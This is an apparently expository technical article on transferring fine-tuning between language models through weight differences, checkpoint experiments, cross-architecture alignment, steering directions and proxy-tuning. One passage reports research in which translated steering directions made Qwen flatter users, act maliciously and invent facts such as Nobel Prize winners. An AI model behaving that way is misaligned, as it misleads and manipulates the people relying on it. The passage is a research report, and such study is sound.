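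Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, apply the same approximation to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

L(V + Δ) ≈ L(V) + g · Δ

Here g is the recipient's gradient, the rate at which its loss rises as each weight increases. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the total is negative, a small enough step along Δ lowers the recipient's loss. For example, if Δ is (0.03, 0, −0.06) and g is (−2, 1, −3), the total is −0.06 + 0 + 0.18 = 0.12, so adding Δ should raise the recipient's loss, even though the training that produced Δ lowered the donor's. Rinaldi and colleagues drop every entry that would raise the recipient's loss, here the third, which leaves −0.06. They estimate the gradient's signs from a handful of labeled examples. In tests on T5 language models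 and CLIP image models, this beat both adding the whole difference and fine-tuning on the same few examples.

This reasoning applies better to real post-training when the training run is short. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) reports that weight differences align closely with the gradient, especially after a single pass through the training data. After longer training, the gradient at the starting point is a less reliable guide to the weight difference.

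### Linear mode connectivity

Researchers often describe two models as close if they have linear mode connectivity, meaning that the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights. To test for it, they mix the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. *AlphaWiSE* (2026), on updating multimodal models, uses eleven mixtures, from 0% to 100% of the second model in steps of 10 points. The barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the value expected from the two ends:

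barrier = max over a of [ L((1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁) − ((1 − a)L(θ₀) + aL(θ₁)) ]

If the two models have losses of 2.0 and 2.2 and their half-and-half mixture has a loss of 2.6, the barrier is at least 0.5. In the two-weight example, the output halfway between (2, 1) and (2.2, 0.9) is 1.995, almost unchanged. Halfway between (2, 1) and (−2, −1), both weights and the output are zero. A barrier can therefore show that two models with similar behavior have different internal arrangements. But the test is indirect, because it measures the loss at points between the two models, whereas a transfer depends on how the recipient responds to Δ, which may point in another direction.

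*Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are usually well connected. A common starting point does not guarantee this, however. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that small disturbances during fine-tuning of OLMo 1B produced higher barriers when training began from later pretraining checkpoints.

In *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023) tested both connectivity and transfer on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. They continued its pretraining on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order. They then fine-tuned the original and updated models on the same classification task and tested 25 mixtures of each pair. Accuracy dipped only slightly in the middle, but it fell sharply when they repeated the test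 with a RoBERTa pretrained separately from scratch.

Qin, Qian and colleagues also added the original model's fine-tuning difference directly to the updated models. The benefit shrank quickly at first as the models trained further, then leveled off, with scores still well above those without fine-tuning. The difference worked best on the model that had gone through all four domains, although that model had trained the longest. The researchers suggest that this was because news, the last domain, most resembled RoBERTa's original training data, which would mean that the kind of text mattered more than the amount.

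Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, ran a similar test on recent models, measuring loss on Wikipedia text at points between base models and their post-trained versions. Wang found no barrier for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama 3.2 1B, moving from the post-trained model toward the base model raised the loss by about 2.7 nats, which divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 15. Most of this rise came from the last of the model's 16 blocks of layers.

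Continued pretraining had a much larger effect. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math by training Qwen2.5 further on code and mathematics. Moving the 1.5B versions back toward their base model raised the loss by 6.7 to 7.8 nats, enough to make the mixtures useless. This suggests that adding Qwen2.5's chat difference to Qwen2.5-Coder might also fail, although Wang did not try that transfer.

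### Five checkpoints of one model

Lin and colleagues ran the controlled experiment on OLMo 2 7B, using five checkpoints from its pretraining as separate base models. M1, M2 and M3 come from the first stage of pretraining, on general web text, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. M4 and M5 come from the second stage, on better web text and technical material, after 6,000 and 12,000 further steps. They fine-tuned every checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, computed the five weight differences, and added each one at full strength to the other four checkpoints. The table gives GSM8K scores as percentages, where Δ1 is the weight difference from fine-tuning M1, and so on.

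| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| + Δ1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| + Δ2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| + Δ3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| + Δ4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| + Δ5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Own fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

With the difference from M4, M5 scored 77.1% on GSM8K, slightly more than the 75.5% from fine-tuning M5 itself. The test has 1,319 questions, so the lead is about 21 questions and could easily be chance. With the difference from M1, M5 scored 19.6%, a fall far too large to be chance.

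Lin and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is closeness. In the table, the best donor for every recipient was indeed the checkpoint just before or just after it. But the number of training steps is a poor measure of closeness. M1 and M2 are 300,000 steps apart and helped each other, while M3 and M4 are only 6,000 steps apart and M3 performed slightly worse with M4's difference added. The change of training data between the two stages probably mattered more.

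The second explanation is the recipient's ability. The best transfer to M1 fell 26.1 points short of M1's own fine-tuning, while the shortfall was only 2.8 points for M4 and disappeared for M5. The transferred difference might depend on skills that weak models do not yet have.

Neither closeness nor the recipient's ability is enough to explain the results alone. The distance between M3 and M4 is the same in both directions, so closeness cannot explain why M3's difference raised M4's score by 4.1 points while M4's difference lowered M3's by 1.8. Ability cannot explain why M5, the strongest recipient, lost 45.9 points from a difference that helped the much weaker M3.

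The direction of transfer may also matter. In six pairs of checkpoints, adding the older model's difference to the newer model raised its score, and the reverse transfer recovered a smaller share of the gap in every pair. A newer difference may rely on things the older checkpoint never learned, which is not a problem in the other direction because the newer checkpoint has learned everything the older one had. The newer checkpoints are also more capable, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of direction from that of ability.

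Lin and colleagues state in their abstract that transfer works best when the two models are "linearly connected in the parameter space". They infer this from the pattern of scores. They report no results for mixtures of the checkpoints and no measurements of loss barriers, so the experiment does not test connectivity directly. They also do not report the sizes of the five differences. M1 had more to learn from the mathematics examples than M5 did, so its difference may have been larger, which would make the first-order approximation less accurate.

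The results also depend on the skill. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, adding M1's difference lowered M5's score by only 1 point and raised M4's by 7.6 points. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues added OLMo 2 7B's full post-training difference to M3, which raised M3's IFEval score from 15.7% to 68.3%, close to the finished Instruct model's 75.6%. But M3's GSM8K score reached only 40.2%, compared with 85.3% for the Instruct model. A nearly untrained checkpoint gained almost nothing from the full difference. Its MMLU score fell from 25.0%, the score expected from guessing, to 1.4%, which suggests it stopped giving usable answers.

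### Differences added to diffusion language models

Recipients that generate text differently are a more demanding test. The models discussed so far are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over repeated passes, in a flexible order and using the text on both sides. Developers often make one by training an autoregressive base model further, sometimes on hundreds of billions of tokens. The result can keep the base model's architecture and lineage even though its weights and its way of generating text have changed.

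In *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) use a method called A2D, which takes the weight change from post-training a diffusion model's autoregressive ancestor and adds it to the diffusion model. They chose the strength of this addition for each model on one test and used the same strength on the other tests. The table shows some of their results.

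| Diffusion recipient | Test | Before | With the difference | After own post-training | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream 7B | IFEval | 49.7 | 59.2 | 63.0 | 71% |
| Dream 7B | MATH-500 | 20.8 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 110% |
| Dream-Coder 7B | HumanEval+ | 57.9 | 67.1 | 77.4 | 47% |
| DiffuCoder 7B | HumanEval+ | 61.6 | 60.4 | 65.9 | −28% |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 3B | GSM8K | 59.1 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 96% |
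| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 3B | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 52.6 | 76.8 | 34% |
| DreamReasoner 8B | MATH-500 | 68.0 | 76.0 | 93.6 | 31% |
| DreamReasoner 8B | AIME 2024 | 5.8 | 21.2 | 71.7 | 23% |

The gains are surprisingly large for such different models, but less reliable than the paper's summary suggests. Dream-Coder and DiffuCoder both descend from Qwen2.5-Coder and received the same difference. Dream-Coder improved, while DiffuCoder scored lower on two of three programming tests and about a point higher on the third. Long reasoning transferred much less completely than ordinary instruction following. The donor for DreamReasoner scored 72.1% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), but adding its difference brought the recipient's score only to 21.2%.

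If a diffusion model has already been post-trained, A2D can blend the difference from that post-training with the donor's. Blending raised the score of Dream's post-trained version from 38.4% to 45.0% on MATH-500, and that of DreamReasoner's from 56.7% to 67.1% on the 2025 AIME.

Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Dream 7B on the same 100,000 mathematics examples, did the same with a pair of programming models, and compared the resulting differences. The cosine similarity within each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.009 for mathematics and 0.016 for programming. But when the researchers added each difference to the diffusion model, the effects on its internal activity were much more similar than the differences themselves, and well above the similarity that random differences produced. This is consistent with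 the first-order account, since JΔ can be similar for two very different values of Δ. So a low cosine between the donor's difference and one trained on the recipient is not a reason to reject a transfer.

Transfer in the opposite direction failed. The autoregressive difference raised Dream's GSM8K score from 66.5% to 81.7%, but Dream's own post-training difference lowered Qwen2.5's from 62.5% to 56.0%. This helps with the question the OLMo checkpoints left open, because Dream and Qwen2.5 started within 4 points of each other, so a large gap in ability cannot explain the asymmetry. Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues attribute it to lineage. Dream descends from the model on which the autoregressive difference was learned, while Qwen2.5 never went through the diffusion training that Dream's difference may rely on. Moving a difference backward can still work, though, as Llama 3.1's post-training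 worked well on Llama 3.0.

Adding differences from continued pretraining also failed to help much. The researchers subtracted Qwen2.5 7B from Qwen2.5-Math 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and added the results to the diffusion model. These differences were 70 to 82 times as large as the post-training ones. There is little reason to expect a first-order approximation to hold for differences this large, and the high losses Wang found between the smaller versions of the same models suggest that it does not.

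Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AR-MAP*, had earlier transferred preference training in the same way. DPO needs the probability a model assigns to a whole answer, but a diffusion model can only estimate this, and the estimates are noisy. They therefore ran DPO on Qwen3 8B and added the resulting weight change to SDAR 8B, a diffusion model descended from it. SDAR's average over six tests rose from 57.1 to 72.2. Running DPO directly on SDAR gave 66.7, and VRPO, a method that uses more compute and is designed to reduce the noise, gave 70.3. The 72.2 average depends on choosing how much to scale the weight change separately for each test. With a scale of 2 throughout, the average was 69.2, slightly below VRPO.

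The best strengths ranged from 2 to 4, and going too high hurt performance. SDAR's GSM8K score fell from 90.8% at a strength of 2 to 60.4% at 3. Lin, Xiong and colleagues argue that the preference difference needs amplifying because the change from diffusion training is far larger and drowns it out. The sizes alone don't establish this, because to first order the effect depends on how sensitive the recipient is to the difference, not on how far its weights moved beforehand. The diffusion model may respond more weakly than the donor, or the original DPO training may have been too light. The recipient's distance from the donor's base was much larger than the preference difference, yet the transfer still worked. Distance between two models is therefore a weak guide unless we also know how they respond to the difference.

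### Checks before a transfer

Lineage is the easiest thing to check, and model documentation usually states it. If the documentation is missing or vague, comparing the weights can help. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan et al., 2025) compares two models' files and counts how many bits differ in the average weight. Classifying pairs below 4 bits as the same family was right 93.5% of the time. Separately pretrained families differed by more than 6 bits. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 differed by about 4 bits, so a result near the threshold calls for other evidence. The method can also distinguish models that have almost identical architectures but unrelated weights, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

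The next check is the size of the difference relative to the donor's base weights, ‖Δ‖ / ‖W‖, where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) uses the same ratio to compare related models. Published values give a rough scale, although studies average over the weights slightly differently. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports 0.0003 for the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 7B and 0.0007 for that of Tülu 3. For complete post-training, Wang found 0.006 for Mistral 7B, 0.045 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.156 for Llama 3.2 1B, the only post-trained model with high losses along the line. The continued-pretraining models were at 0.3 or above. No study here establishes a cutoff, but a ratio of 0.3 or more is a good reason to expect failure.

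A user with a few labeled examples can also compute g · Δ for the recipient, which requires gradients but no training. A positive value suggests that adding Δ would increase the loss. A negative value is only weak evidence that adding Δ would help, because g · Δ approximates the effect of very small steps, and adding Δ at full strength may be a large step.

The most informative check is to build the combined model and test it on a few hundred questions. With 200 questions, a score near 65% has a standard error of about 3 points. A test of that size can reveal a collapse like M5's, but it can't confirm a gain of 1 or 2 points.

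This check is worth doing even for a routine update. *Heirloom* (2026) studies personal adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for individual users. When Qwen3 4B received an update that kept its architecture, copying the old adapters to the new version reduced accuracy by 7.2 points on average and made results worse for 18 of 19 users. The update had changed the base weights and the way the model encodes word positions. Training a new adapter to reproduce the old model's behavior on stored inputs kept accuracy within 0.8 points of the old model's.

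### Training the combined model further

If a small test goes badly, further training may still make the transfer work. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all twenty combinations of OLMo checkpoint and transferred difference on the same mathematics examples. M5's GSM8K score rose from 19.6% to 78.6% with M1's difference, and from 17.3% to 78.7% with M2's. Fine-tuning M5 without transfer gave 75.5%. The fast recovery suggests that the bad differences had disrupted M5's arithmetic ability without erasing it.

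The quality of the initial transfer hardly affected the final score. M4's difference gave M5 its best score before further training but its lowest afterward, 77.2%. On GSM8K, all twenty combinations finished above ordinary fine-tuning of the same checkpoint, and they usually improved faster during training. On three tests unlike the training data, M5 with M4's difference did about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 2 points higher on one, 2 points lower on another and the same on the third.

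However, the comparison is biased toward the transfer. The borrowed difference came from training on the same examples, so the combined model had in effect trained on them twice and the ordinary model only once. Lin and colleagues do not report results for a second round of ordinary fine-tuning, and the extra round might explain much of the 2- to 3-point advantage on M5. The further training was also a full run of about 240,000 examples, although the faster improvement suggests that a shorter run could capture much of the benefit.

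They also carried differences forward through a series of releases. At each new checkpoint, they added the latest difference, fine-tuned the result and computed a new difference for the next checkpoint. M3 reached 67.0% this way, compared with 62.7% when it received only M2's ordinary difference before fine-tuning. For M4 and M5, the two approaches differed by no more than 0.3 points. This method suits a developer who keeps the fine-tuning data and expects regular updates to the base model. Someone borrowing post-training from Meta or Alibaba usually does not have the original data and would have to find a substitute to do the same.

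## Moving a weight difference between different architectures

Separately pretrained models start from different random weights, so a weight in one model has no particular relation to the weight at the same position in another. Adding a weight difference from one to the other therefore changes the wrong things, even if their weight matrices have the same shape. If the models differ in width, meaning the length of their internal vectors, the addition is impossible. Researchers have to work out how the two models' internals correspond and translate the difference before adding it. Two methods published in 2026 do this with partial success on image classifiers and older language models, but neither has been shown to transfer chat or safety training.

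### Why positions do not correspond

A donor network might have one input, x, and two hidden neurons. The first neuron's value, h₁, is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The second neuron's value, h₂, is −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. The output is 3h₁ + h₂, so the network gives 6 for an input of 2, and 2 for an input of −2. A recipient has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so its h₁ is the donor's h₂ and its h₂ is the donor's h₁. Its output is h₁ + 3h₂, which equals the donor's output for every input.

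Suppose fine-tuning changes the donor's output weights from (3, 1) to (4, 1). The donor now gives 8 for an input of 2 and still gives 2 for −2. The weight difference is (1, 0), and adding it to the recipient's output weights of (1, 3) gives (2, 3). The recipient still gives 6 for an input of 2, but its output for −2 has doubled to 4. Adding (0, 1) instead would have reproduced the donor's change.

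A layer's n neurons can be arranged in n! orders without changing what the network computes. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced three algorithms that reorder one network's neurons to match another's. After reordering, there was no loss barrier on the straight line between the weights of two separately trained image classifiers. The paper also gave a counterexample to the theory that reordering is always enough to remove the barrier.

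Rotation is a broader symmetry. If one part of a network produces a vector h and the next part multiplies it by a table W, rotating h by R and replacing W with WRᵀ leaves the result unchanged, because WRᵀRh = Wh. A rotation mixes all the entries of h, so a feature that one model stores in a single entry may be spread over hundreds in another. Applying a function such as the one above to each neuron separately rules out most rotations at that point, but transformers, the architecture of the models discussed here, also have many linear connections that allow them.

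Separately pretrained models seem to differ by something close to a rotation. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung et al., 2026) compared two image models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Mostly the same inputs had similar internal vectors in both models, but the two models' vectors for any given input pointed in almost unrelated directions. Rotating one model's vectors brought the two sets much closer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also finds that models match approximately up to a rotation.

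### Translating the difference

The repair starts with a small set of calibration inputs. The user runs both models on them and records the vectors that enter each layer. Let H_A be the table of the donor's vectors, with one row per token or image patch, and H_B the recipient's table for the same inputs. The user then looks for a map T that turns one into the other:

minimize ‖H_A T − H_B‖² subject to T Tᵀ = I

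The condition on T lets it rotate or reflect the donor's vectors but not stretch them. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. The user computes C = H_Aᵀ H_B and factors it by singular value decomposition, which writes any table as a rotation, a stretch and another rotation:

C = P S Qᵀ, and so T = P Qᵀ

Leaving out the stretch S gives the best length-preserving map. If the recipient is wider than the donor, T places the donor's space inside the recipient's larger one. If the recipient is narrower, the map keeps only as many of the best-matched directions as fit.

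A layer's weights connect an input space to an output space, so the user needs one map for each, T_in and T_out. The translated difference is

Δ_B = T_outᵀ Δ_A T_in

and the user adds αΔ_B to the recipient's weights. From right to left, the formula converts the recipient's incoming vector to the donor's coordinates, applies the donor's learned change and converts the result back.

In the two-neuron example, inputs of 2 and −2 give hidden values of (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the donor, and (0, 2) and (2, 0) in the recipient. C therefore has zeros on the diagonal and fours elsewhere, and T_in swaps the two entries. The outputs already match, so T_out is 1. The difference (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), which is correct for the recipient.

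*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello et al., 2026) uses this procedure in a method called THESEUS. (The paper's final formula has misplaced transposes, so its matrix dimensions do not match. The version here follows from the paper's derivation.) THESEUS fits T_out to the vectors that leave each layer, which requires only running the models forward. The ban on stretching was essential. With 64 calibration images, ordinary least-squares maps cut a recipient's accuracy from 58.8% to 4.5%, while THESEUS raised it to 66.6%. A small sample leaves many directions poorly measured, and an unrestricted map can greatly magnify them.

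Son and colleagues' method, BiCo, differs in how it fits T_out. They start from how training produces a weight difference. In plain gradient descent, each step changes a layer by an amount that depends on its input x and on g, the rate at which the loss rises as each entry of the layer's output increases. Over the whole run,

Δ = −Σₜ ηₜ gₜᵀ xₜ

where η is the step size. The input side of Δ is therefore made of activations, the vectors inside the model, but the output side is made of gradients. So BiCo fits T_in to the activations and T_out to the gradients. This requires a backward pass through both models and, in these experiments, labeled examples.

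The derivation is approximate because both studies fine-tuned with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. But an experiment supports using gradients. In a transfer between two image models of the same architecture, with 100 calibration images, BiCo reached an average accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 69.0% for THESEUS. Aligning only the input side gave 61.2%, slightly below the unmodified recipient's 62.2%.

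### Results on image classification

Both studies used CLIP models, which match images to text and so can classify images before any fine-tuning. The eight tasks included classifying satellite photographs, traffic signs, handwritten digits and makes of car. The table gives average accuracy in percent, as reported in each method's own paper.

| Donor and recipient | Method | Calibration images | Before | With translated difference | After own fine-tuning | Share of gap recovered |
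|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 to a wider model | THESEUS | 1,600 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 90.4 | 34% |
| ViT-B/16 to a wider model | BiCo | 100 | 57.7 | 76.5 | 92.9 | 54% |
| Same architecture, different pretraining data | THESEUS | 20 per class | 60.3 | 75.5 | 92.3 | 47% |
| Same architecture, different pretraining data | BiCo | 20 per class | 62.2 | 83.0 | 92.9 | 68% |
| ViT-B/16 to a wider and deeper model | THESEUS | 320 | 73.6 | 80.2 | 94.6 | 32% |
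| ViT-B/16 to a wider and deeper model | BiCo | 100 | 73.0 | 83.2 | 94.7 | 47% |

(For the last row, Son and colleagues print a starting average of 70.3%, but their eight scores average 73.0%, which makes the gain about 10 points instead of 13.)

Translating the difference clearly matters. When Rinaldi and colleagues instead padded the original difference with zeros to fit the wider recipient, accuracy fell slightly. Sending a random difference through the fitted maps raised accuracy by less than half a point, so the gain from the translated difference came from what the donor had learned. In Son and colleagues' tests, a method based on reordering neurons gained only 1.6 points, even though the architectures matched.

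The direct comparison between the methods is less certain. In Son and colleagues' runs on the wider model, THESEUS reached only 61.5% with 100 images, whereas Rinaldi and colleagues reported 64.6% with 32. Part of this gap may come from tuning, because Rinaldi and colleagues used labeled validation data to choose the best strength for each result and Son and colleagues did not. BiCo's lead in these tests is large enough that it is probably real, but tuning could change its size.

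The averages also combine very different results from individual tasks. On the wider model, BiCo raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 57.0% to 92.9%, but it raised accuracy on makes of car only from 84.5% to 85.2%, where fine-tuning reached 90.1%. The car task has 196 classes, so 100 calibration images could not include one of each. The choice of images also matters, since drawing all 100 from a single class reduced BiCo's average from 76.5% to 66.0%.

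Someone with labeled images could train on them instead. Son and colleagues tested this with a single training step, to match the computation BiCo uses. With five images per class, the step gave 67.2%, compared with 78.5% for BiCo and 61.7% for THESEUS. But training could continue past one step, and a few dozen more steps might close much of the gap with BiCo. The translated difference can also serve as a starting point for training. Rinaldi and colleagues found that a model with the difference added needed about 50 steps to get as far as the model without it did in 150.

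Models of different depths also need a rule for pairing their layers. Son and colleagues matched layers by relative position, so a layer halfway up the recipient received its difference from one about halfway up the donor. Rinaldi and colleagues instead stretched the donor from 12 blocks to 24 by inserting averages of neighboring blocks. Stretching lowered the donor's accuracy to 8.5% before fine-tuning and 17.9% after it, but the difference between the two stretched versions still raised the recipient's accuracy by 6.6 points.

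### Language models and the missing chat tests

The language experiments mostly moved differences from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large. T5, a 2019 model family, predates chat post-training. The tasks were to judge how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Both studies translated the difference for the encoder, the part that reads the text, then trained a new classifier on top of it.

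With 640 examples, THESEUS raised average accuracy from 57.9% to 79.9%, compared with 87.9% for full fine-tuning on all the data. With 3,200 examples, the new classifier did well without the transfer, and the gain shrank to 4 points. Son and colleagues used only 50 examples and measured accuracy of 54.7% without a transfer, 60.6% with THESEUS and 67.0% with BiCo.

Training a new classifier makes the transfer easier, because the classifier can adapt to the encoder's output. Rinaldi and colleagues also reused the donor's classifier unchanged, which is closer to transferring a complete behavior. Accuracy then rose from 42.4%, about the level of guessing, to 58.8%, which is about a third of the way to the 91.1% achieved by full fine-tuning.

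The only test of generated text was news summarization. Rinaldi and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5 and moved the weight difference to T5 v1.1. The score for overlap with reference summaries rose from 0.105 to at most 0.144, compared with 0.282 after fine-tuning, so the transfer recovered at most 22% of the gap. Google made Flan-T5 by training T5 v1.1 models further, so if the two models were the same size, they shared a lineage and the transfer was easier than one between unrelated models.

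Neither study tested instruction following, multi-turn conversation, refusals or step-by-step reasoning. All the differences came from short fine-tuning runs on one task each, whereas post-training changes many behaviors at once. A classifier can also work despite errors that would make a chat model incoherent, because it only has to rank the right label first and doesn't have to produce hundreds of tokens in a row. Son and colleagues limit their claims to related architectures and say that models with different tokenizers may need a more general form of alignment.

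*Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes moving low-rank updates, a compact form of weight difference, between language model families without data. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a reusable safety adapter and evaluates it on five instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, GLM and Llama families. The method must learn a set of layer coefficients for each recipient model, so each transfer requires some training.

### Translating a direction instead of a weight difference

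A simpler thing to move is a steering direction, a single vector that the user adds to a model's activations while it runs. One way to find a direction for flattery, for example, is to average the activations on flattering replies and subtract the average on neutral ones. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) shows that small steering changes and small weight changes have nearly the same first-order effect on a layer. The paper's trained steering came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average. But unlike a fixed direction, which pushes every input the same way, this steering computed a different shift for each input, as a weight change does.

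Directions need translating for the same reason as weight differences. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits a map from one model's activations to the other's on neutral text:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

A steering direction δ then becomes Mδ. The constant b drops out because a direction is a difference between two activations.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) moved directions between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, which have different developers and tokenizers. They trained a crosscoder, a dictionary of 131,072 features that reconstructs the activations of both models. Most of the features are shared, and each shared feature has one direction in Llama and another in Qwen. They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers. Where the tokenizers split a word differently, they paired the activations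 at the end of the matching stretch of text.

They then took a direction for sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, that an independent method had found in Llama. To translate it, they picked the 10 shared features whose Llama vectors were most similar to it, averaged the matching Qwen vectors with the similarities as weights, and rescaled the result to the original length:

v_B = Σ wᵢ dᵢ / Σ wᵢ

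Here dᵢ is the Qwen vector for feature i and wᵢ is the cosine similarity. The single feature closest to the sycophancy direction had a similarity of only 0.38, but adding the translated direction still made Qwen flatter users and agree with them much as Llama did. Directions for malice and for inventing facts also transferred, and both models made up Nobel Prize winners when steered with the direction for inventing facts.

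This is the most striking transfer between unrelated chat models, but the evidence consists of sample replies. Jiralerspong and Bricken did not score the three transfers or compare them with directions found in Qwen itself. Qwen had been through its own post-training and could presumably flatter already, so the translated direction only had to bring out that behavior. This is much easier than giving a base model the ability to hold a conversation.

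Studies that measured such transfers report mixed results. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved directions that change the language of a reply from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) moved probes, which detect a concept without changing the model's behavior, from a 7B Qwen model to Mistral 7B. The probes scored from 0.67 to 0.97 across five concepts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

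Jiralerspong and Bricken found two directions that barely transferred between models. One, in Qwen, controls agreement with Chinese government positions, and the other, in Llama, controls claims of American superiority. Each had a strong effect in its own model but almost none in the other when the researchers transferred it with a separately trained linear map. They do not say whether these directions came from pretraining or post-training. If distinctive traits like these often come from a developer's own post-training, the behaviors someone would most want to copy from another company's model may be among the hardest to translate.

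## Adding a small tuned model's logit shift to a larger model

Logit shifts avoid the problem of matching two models' internals, because models that share a vocabulary score the same list of tokens. A developer can post-train a 7B model, or download a post-trained one, and use it to steer a 70B base model. Mitchell and colleagues published this method in October 2023 as emulated fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues published the same formula in January 2024 as proxy-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues derived the formula from reinforcement learning theory. The derivation gives a reason to expect the method to work and shows where it is only approximate.

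### The reward implied by a tuned model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers want answers that earn a high reward, but they also want the model to stay near its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. They therefore choose the model π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π, and it is zero when the two models agree. The number β sets the penalty for moving. The best possible model is

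π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the starting model gives each a 50% chance, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β at 1, the better answer rises to 73%. With β at 0.5, moving is cheaper and it rises to 88%.

π* is the best model because the objective for any π equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

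*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges the solution to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so dropping it does not change which model is best. The remaining term is the scale β times the implicit reward, which is the log of the ratio between the tuned model's probability and its starting model's.

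Mitchell and colleagues point out that any tuned model has an implicit reward, even one trained only by supervised fine-tuning. That is true by construction. If the reward is defined as the log ratio, the tuned model is automatically the one that maximizes it. The substantive step is to keep the reward and replace the starting model with a larger one:

new(y|x) ∝ π_large(y|x) · π_tuned(y|x) / π_small(y|x)

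The sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling". The result is the best model that anyone could get by training the large base model on the small model's implicit reward with the same penalty. (A weaker penalty corresponds to a strength above 1.)

Post-training the large model directly might optimize a somewhat different reward, because the small model's log ratio reflects what a small model learned from the training data, and a large model might have learned more. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) applies the same formula to a different problem, removing a model's knowledge of later events so that researchers can test its forecasts on past data. It notes that the formula can recover the intended large model exactly if that model's logits differ from the original's in a linear way, meaning that the large model's own shift is a multiple of the small pair's shift.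 There is no general reason for this to hold, so the method has to be tested.

### Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who was born in Paris in 1955. The following probabilities are invented, and each possible answer counts as one token.

| Token | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Small tuned ÷ small base | Result |
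|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.675 |
| New York | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.225 |
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.100 |

The last column is the large base model's probability times the ratio. These products already add up to 1, so they need no rescaling.

Both base models favor the year, which is true of Yo-Yo Ma but does not answer the question. Tuning taught the small model to answer a "where" question with a place, so the ratio raises the probability of both cities and lowers that of the year. The small tuned model gives the two cities equal probability, so the preference for Paris comes entirely from the large base model, where Paris was three times as likely as New York, and it remains three times as likely after the shift.

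If both small models had wrongly favored New York to the same degree, the error would have canceled in the ratio, but an error introduced by tuning would not. Suppose the small tuned model had instead given Paris 0.15, New York 0.75 and the year 0.10. The ratios would be 0.75 for Paris and 3.75 for New York, and the final probabilities would be 32% for Paris and 54% for New York, even though the large model preferred Paris. The method therefore works best when tuning changes how the small model responds without teaching it false facts.

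### Whole answers and single tokens

The derivation applies to whole answers. Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible, so both groups apply the formula to one token at a time and rescale the probabilities at each step.

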